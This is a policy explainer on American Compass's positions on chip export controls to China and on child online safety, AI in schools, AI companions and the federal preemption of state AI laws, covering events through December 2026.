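The equipment ban is the hardest to carry out because many of the suppliers are foreign. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and existing controls keep those out of China. But China can still buy many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, and accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of them in 2024. Chinese firms are trying to use these older machines to make more advanced chips than the machines were designed for, accepting more defects and higher costs. If American suppliers alone stopped selling to China, Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their customers.

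American Compass's solution is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. For example, if a Japanese company uses covered American software or machinery to make a part for a factory in Shanghai, the Commerce Department can require it to get an American license to sell the part, even though both companies are foreign and the part never enters the United States. A company that sells without the license risks American penalties. The rule affects many companies because firms throughout the chip industry use American technology. The first Trump administration used it to cut Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan.

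American Compass would use the rule narrowly at first, for example to stop Japanese firms from supplying Chinese buyers with a critical component of deep ultraviolet machines. Allies would get a chance to impose their own controls before the rule was applied, and might receive help with critical mineral supplies. Foreign manufacturers might respond by replacing American technology, which would weaken the rule over time.

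### The case for selling

The main objection to a ban is that it helps the Chinese firms it is meant to hold back. If Chinese AI companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips and then compete with Nvidia abroad. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He had earlier valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

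Some conservatives agree. Americans for Tax Reform, a free-market group, has promoted the argument that China responded to the controls with more than $150 billion in subsidies, and that Huawei now makes "near-frontier" chips at scale and offers AI through its cloud service in nine major countries. The economist Stephen Moore, writing for Fox News, argued that bans encourage China to make its own chips faster and close markets to American companies. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a Chatham House comment reproduced by Wired-Gov, argues only that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

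This objection is awkward for American Compass because it resembles the group's own case for tariffs. If keeping foreign goods out of the United States helps American factories grow, then keeping Nvidia's chips out of China should help Huawei grow.

American Compass replies that Chinese leaders want self-sufficiency for political reasons and will pursue it whatever Nvidia sells. Castro opposes broad new controls, but his evidence supports this reply. In November 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centers to use domestic chips, and two months later discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200. Those restrictions also reduce the revenue Nvidia could lose from an American ban.

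But Chinese leaders' determination does not determine how quickly Huawei improves, and a ban on chip sales could speed up its progress by giving it more customers. American Compass replies that the computing power China would gain from continued sales matters more than a slight delay to its own chips. It cites an estimate that even H20 sales extend China's AI capabilities by months, if not years, but it does not estimate how much sooner a ban would bring better Huawei chips. Its case therefore depends on the equipment ban, because extra customers would do little for Huawei if it could not make more chips.

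Supporters of sales also say that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software will find it hard to switch to other chips. American Compass points out that large American cloud companies are designing their own chips, and that leading AI labs are making their models work on several kinds of chips. If these companies can avoid depending on Nvidia, Chinese firms with government support probably can too.

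On lost revenue, Cass notes that the chip companies are already among the most profitable in the world and have no trouble raising money for research. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell them to other buyers. That argument would be weaker if demand fell, and it doesn't apply to equipment makers such as ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### From the H200 decision to the defense bill

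Government policy first moved away from what American Compass wanted. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban a few months later. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump said in December that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 allowed officials to consider licenses for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions.

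Cass testified against the sales before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14. In the statement American Compass published, he began by reading from the administration's AI Action Plan, which says the United States should deny adversaries advanced computing power. He said the administration had "inexplicably reversed course" and urged Congress to intervene through legislation such as the AI OVERWATCH Act.

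The January rule remains in force, but Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026. In December, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

By then American Compass was backing three bills. On August 27 its policy director, Chris Griswold, joined Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, in asking House leaders to include the bills in the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. Their letter, published by Hammond's think tank as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), cited reports that developers had trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China.

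The table gives the committee votes from the letter and the main provisions that *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described on December 4.

| Bill | House committee vote, 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2, January 21 | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; targets remote access to advanced chips; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
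| Chip Security Act | 42–0, March 26 | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | 36–8, April 22 | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; gives allies 150 days to align their controls |

The bills would carry out much of "Stop Selling the Rope", but not its complete ban. Officials could still license the H200, the chip Cass testified against, unless Congress blocked the sale. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning that work outright.

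Chinese officials objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Castro warned that the AI OVERWATCH Act could expose sales to political uncertainty even when they met existing rules. In his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to keep measures that could harm the AI chip industry out of the defense bill.

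By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate version had cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last holdout on the chip measures, backed them for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the bill.

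But two days before Scott's endorsement, Trump played down calls for tighter controls on Blackwell chips and suggested that he might accept selling them to China once newer chips arrive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defense bill. As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the current bill, which still needed approval from both chambers and Trump's signature.

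## Where does American Compass stand on Big Tech, state AI laws and the split on the right?

American Compass wants the federal government to stop Big Tech, the largest American technology companies, from doing business with children without their parents' consent. Its staff have proposed age checks, parental approval for apps and federal standards for AI in schools. The right is divided over whether Washington should stop states from regulating AI. A search found no statements on that question by American Compass, Cass or the magazine Commonplace.

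### Children as customers

Brad Littlejohn, American Compass's director of programs and education, has written much of its recent work on Big Tech. In a 2026 brief, he argues that online companies bypass parents and deal directly with children. Even a free app has terms of service, which are a contract, and the child gives up personal data to use the app. The company uses the data to sell advertising and keep the child online longer. Littlejohn cites Instagram's own estimate that a teenage user is worth $270 over a lifetime. His complaint resembles Cass's about finance, since both men object to firms making money in ways that do the public no good.

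Littlejohn finds the same problem in schools. In American Compass' *Teaching to the Tech* (2025), he describes how Apple and Google won over classrooms with discounts and how technology companies gave schools products that had sold badly elsewhere. By 2013 Apple was selling $1 billion of education technology a quarter. Reading and math scores later fell to their lowest levels in decades.

Littlejohn concedes that the timing alone does not show that screens caused the decline. He cites a finding that students who used a computer for English work for less than half an hour a day scored 23 points higher in reading than those who used one for four hours or more. Schools may put struggling students on computers more often, so this gap proves little. The research center J-PAL's review of 126 studies is better evidence. It found that giving students more access to computers did not raise grades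 or test scores, but that software that lets them work at their own pace was very promising, especially in math. AI tutors are more like that software than like laptops alone, so the review is a stronger argument against buying devices than against AI tutoring.

Littlejohn wants schools to teach students about AI but not use it to teach every subject. To sell AI products to school districts using federal money, companies would first need federal certification that the products meet standards of safety, transparency and teaching quality. This puts him at odds with the Trump administration, which has promoted AI throughout the curriculum and collected pledges of support from 139 companies and organizations. American Compass adds in its summary of his paper that 80 percent of "educational apps" send student data to advertisers and data firms.

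### Age checks, from Social Security to the app store

American Compass first proposed that the government verify ages itself. Chris Griswold presented the idea with Cass on its podcast, and its September 2022 brief, *Create the public infrastructure to protect children online*, explains how it would work. Users would give the Social Security Administration their Social Security number and receive a temporary code by text or email. They would then give the code to a website, which would check it against the government's database and learn only the user's age.

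A government-issued code would reveal less to the website than a scan of a driver's license. But the government would issue the code and then receive the website's query, so it could work out who visits which sites unless engineers designed the system to prevent it. A child could also borrow a parent's code.

By 2026 Littlejohn wanted Apple and Google to check users' ages. He supports the App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in May 2025. The act would require the two companies' app stores to record each user's age category, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for each download or in-app purchase. He opposes the Parents Over Platforms Act, which Apple and Google support, because it would make most of these duties voluntary and accept whatever age a child types in.

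Littlejohn also wants to rewrite the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but platforms generally comply by asking for a date of birth, which children can lie about. He would raise the age to at least 16, require parental consent, and hold companies responsible when they should have known that a user was a minor. He would also extend the law to AI systems that train on children's data.

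None of these measures would break up a company or block a merger, as antitrust law can. Market power even makes the app-store act easier to enforce, because almost all phone apps in the United States come through two companies' stores. Enforcement would be harder if antitrust cases opened phones to many rival stores.

Griswold has backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm minors. Griswold's *Protecting Children Online Is a Worthwhile Endeavor* rejects the idea that online spaces should go unregulated because they are everywhere. Free-market groups object mainly on free-speech grounds. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *American Compass Dodges KOSA's Deficiencies* replies that checking identification at a bar affects nobody's speech, while this bill would threaten the rights of adults. The Senate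 passed the bill 91–3 in July 2024, but it died in the House.

Regulating contracts is supposed to avoid that objection, because the law would apply to the agreement whatever the app contains. A federal judge nevertheless blocked Texas's version of the app-store act. The judge treated it as a restriction on speech, partly because it exempted some apps. Littlejohn expects Texas to win on appeal, noting that in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld another Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But states have clear authority to keep obscene material from minors, whereas the app-store law would also require a parent's permission for a newspaper or Bible app.

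### AI companions

Littlejohn's brief lists sexually explicit "AI companions", chatbots that act as a friend or partner, among the newest dangers to children. He had already warned against emotional attachment to chatbots in *Call the Midwife*, an essay for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life. The essay calls it unhealthy for children to form deep bonds with "a next-token prediction algorithm", a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. He and Cass also discussed AI toys and companions in the American Compass podcast episode *The Tech Revolution in America's Schools with Brad Littlejohn* (November 2025).

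The two laws he proposes would do little about children's conversations with chatbots. Under the app-store act, a parent who approves a chatbot for homework also approves it for everything else it can do. The COPPA changes would restrict what a company does with a child's data, but a companion chatbot could encourage dependence without selling that data.

Tutor and Dorsey (2025) write in *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* that companions deepen loneliness by imitating friendship: they remember earlier chats, send personalized messages and make voice calls. State legislators have been more active on chatbots than Congress. They introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). A broad federal ban on state AI laws could therefore remove protections that American Compass's own proposals would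 not replace.

### The fight over state AI laws

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. When Congress overrides state laws, which is called preemption, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, but the bill's moratorium included none.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. His version required states to accept the moratorium to get a share of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). As opposition grew, supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted laws that apply to everyone, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the campaign against the moratorium. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections, such as the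 Kids Online Safety Act, before stopping states from acting.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn fell apart, so not every senator who voted for removal opposed the idea.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill. Trump publicly backed the effort the next day, Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Around the same time, a draft executive order leaked that would have had the Justice Department challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department withhold broadband money from some states. Republican lawmakers objected that the draft violated federalism, according to Reason (2025).

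Much of the anger fell on David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The leaked order would have given him immense influence, according to *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), an article carried by the Institute for Family Studies. By early December, congressional leaders had left preemption out of the defense bill.

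Trump signed an executive order anyway on December 11. Populists in his movement had tried and failed to change it at the last minute, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). A president cannot cancel state laws, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), so Trump relied on lawsuits and on conditions attached to federal grants. Lawyers at Fenwick note that the order spares state laws on children and on state governments' own use of AI (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, 2025).

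On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework for Congress to turn into law. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida that welcomed the framework, it asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave states their traditional police powers and control of zoning. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework* (2026) describes it as only a few pages long and mostly a list of things the government should not do.

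In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create national rules and override, or preempt, state ones. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption needs support from both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Republicans have. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption law.

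### What American Compass said meanwhile

American Compass published on other AI subjects throughout this period. Littlejohn's work on classrooms appeared in September 2025, and the podcast on AI toys came out on November 28, between the leaked draft and the signed order. Cass testified about chips in January 2026. Littlejohn's brief on parental consent, which cites events from March 2026, does not mention preemption.

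The brief praises the app-store laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana, but that doesn't establish support for state AI regulation in general. Trump's order exempts state laws on children, so someone could support both the order and the app-store laws. Littlejohn also wants a single federal app-store law, which someone could favor whether or not states remain free to regulate AI in general.

Its allies' positions do not establish American Compass's own view of state AI laws either. The Institute for Family Studies, which published Littlejohn's essay, has campaigned against preemption. Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation joined American Compass on chip controls, but this does not show where the Foundation for American Innovation stands on state AI laws, or whether the three groups agree about them.

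### What each side would let states do

The people around Sacks belong to the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast and regulated lightly. Free-market groups largely agree with them on limiting state AI laws but differ on how long the limits should last. In June 2025, Americans for Tax Reform endorsed the full ten-year moratorium. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter from the following January, calls for a limited period of preemption while Congress writes lasting rules.

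Family conservatives want states to keep their powers. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation opposed the House moratorium because it would remove state safeguards without replacing them (Cochrane, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, 2025). Family conservatives also want federal rules for children. The American Principles Project, a socially conservative campaign group, counts the App Store Accountability Act among its top priorities (Schweppe, *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year*, 2026).

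| Group | State AI laws | Federal rules it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right in the White House | Challenge many in court and attach conditions to federal grants; spare laws on children | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Free-market coalition | Suspend certain AI laws for a limited time | A lasting framework, written during the pause |
| Family conservatives | Let states keep enforcing them | Age checks and parental consent |
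| American Compass | No statement found; supports state app-store laws | Parental consent, a stronger COPPA, certification of AI sold to schools |

Supporters of preemption make a good point that Google can afford lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, while a startup with ten employees may not be able to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that complicated rules therefore protect the largest firms (*AI at a Crossroads*). If he is right, state regulation could strengthen the companies that American Compass distrusts. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), JD Vance makes the more partisan argument that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

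Both arguments support having one national rule, but the 2025 moratorium would have left nobody in charge of most AI-specific regulation. A temporary pause on state laws would also give companies less reason to accept a federal one, and Congress can take a long time to pass even popular measures. The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, got 91 votes in the Senate but did not become law.

Opponents of preemption worry most about children. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group that supported the moratorium, says ordinary laws against fraud, abuse and negligence would still apply to AI. But those laws mostly work after someone has been harmed, and do not require a company to check a child's age beforehand. A court may also take years to decide whether a chatbot's maker is responsible. The exemption in Trump's order addresses much of the concern about children, but it does not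 cover state laws that protect adults, such as rules on how employers use AI in hiring.

Polls suggest that many people want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83 percent of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. Those figures do not show whether people want federal or state rules. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized, found that Americans opposed, by three to one, adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill. The institute was campaigning against the measure, so the poll's wording deserves some caution.

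### Friends in office

American Compass has close ties to senior Republicans. Vance and Marco Rubio, Griswold's former boss, both spoke at its 2025 gala. On AI, though, Vance has often sided with the tech right. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, he promised a "pro-worker" approach to AI, which sounds like Cass, but also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He later argued for preemption.

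Josh Hawley shares American Compass's interest in organized labor, but he is more hostile to the AI industry than Cass is. Hawley voted to strike the moratorium and has attacked AI "cheerleaders", while Cass wants firms to automate faster. *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026), published in a religious magazine, presents AI as a test of the moral covenant that holds the nation together, whereas Cass starts from arithmetic about productivity.

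It is hard to trace any AI measure to American Compass. Littlejohn's brief endorsed the App Store Accountability Act after Lee had introduced it and three states had passed versions of it. Two senators wrote the Kids Online Safety Act. The strongest case for influence is on the chip bills, because Cass testified for the AI OVERWATCH Act a week before a House committee approved it almost unanimously. But the bill already existed, and such a lopsided vote probably did not depend on one witness. American Compass's influence is clearer on the TEAM Act, which grew out of one of its papers but concerns labor law, not AI.

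If the government adopted Littlejohn's certification program for classroom AI, the policy would be easier to trace to American Compass, which designed it. The administration has invited technology companies into schools, and the program would also require it to start rejecting some of their products.
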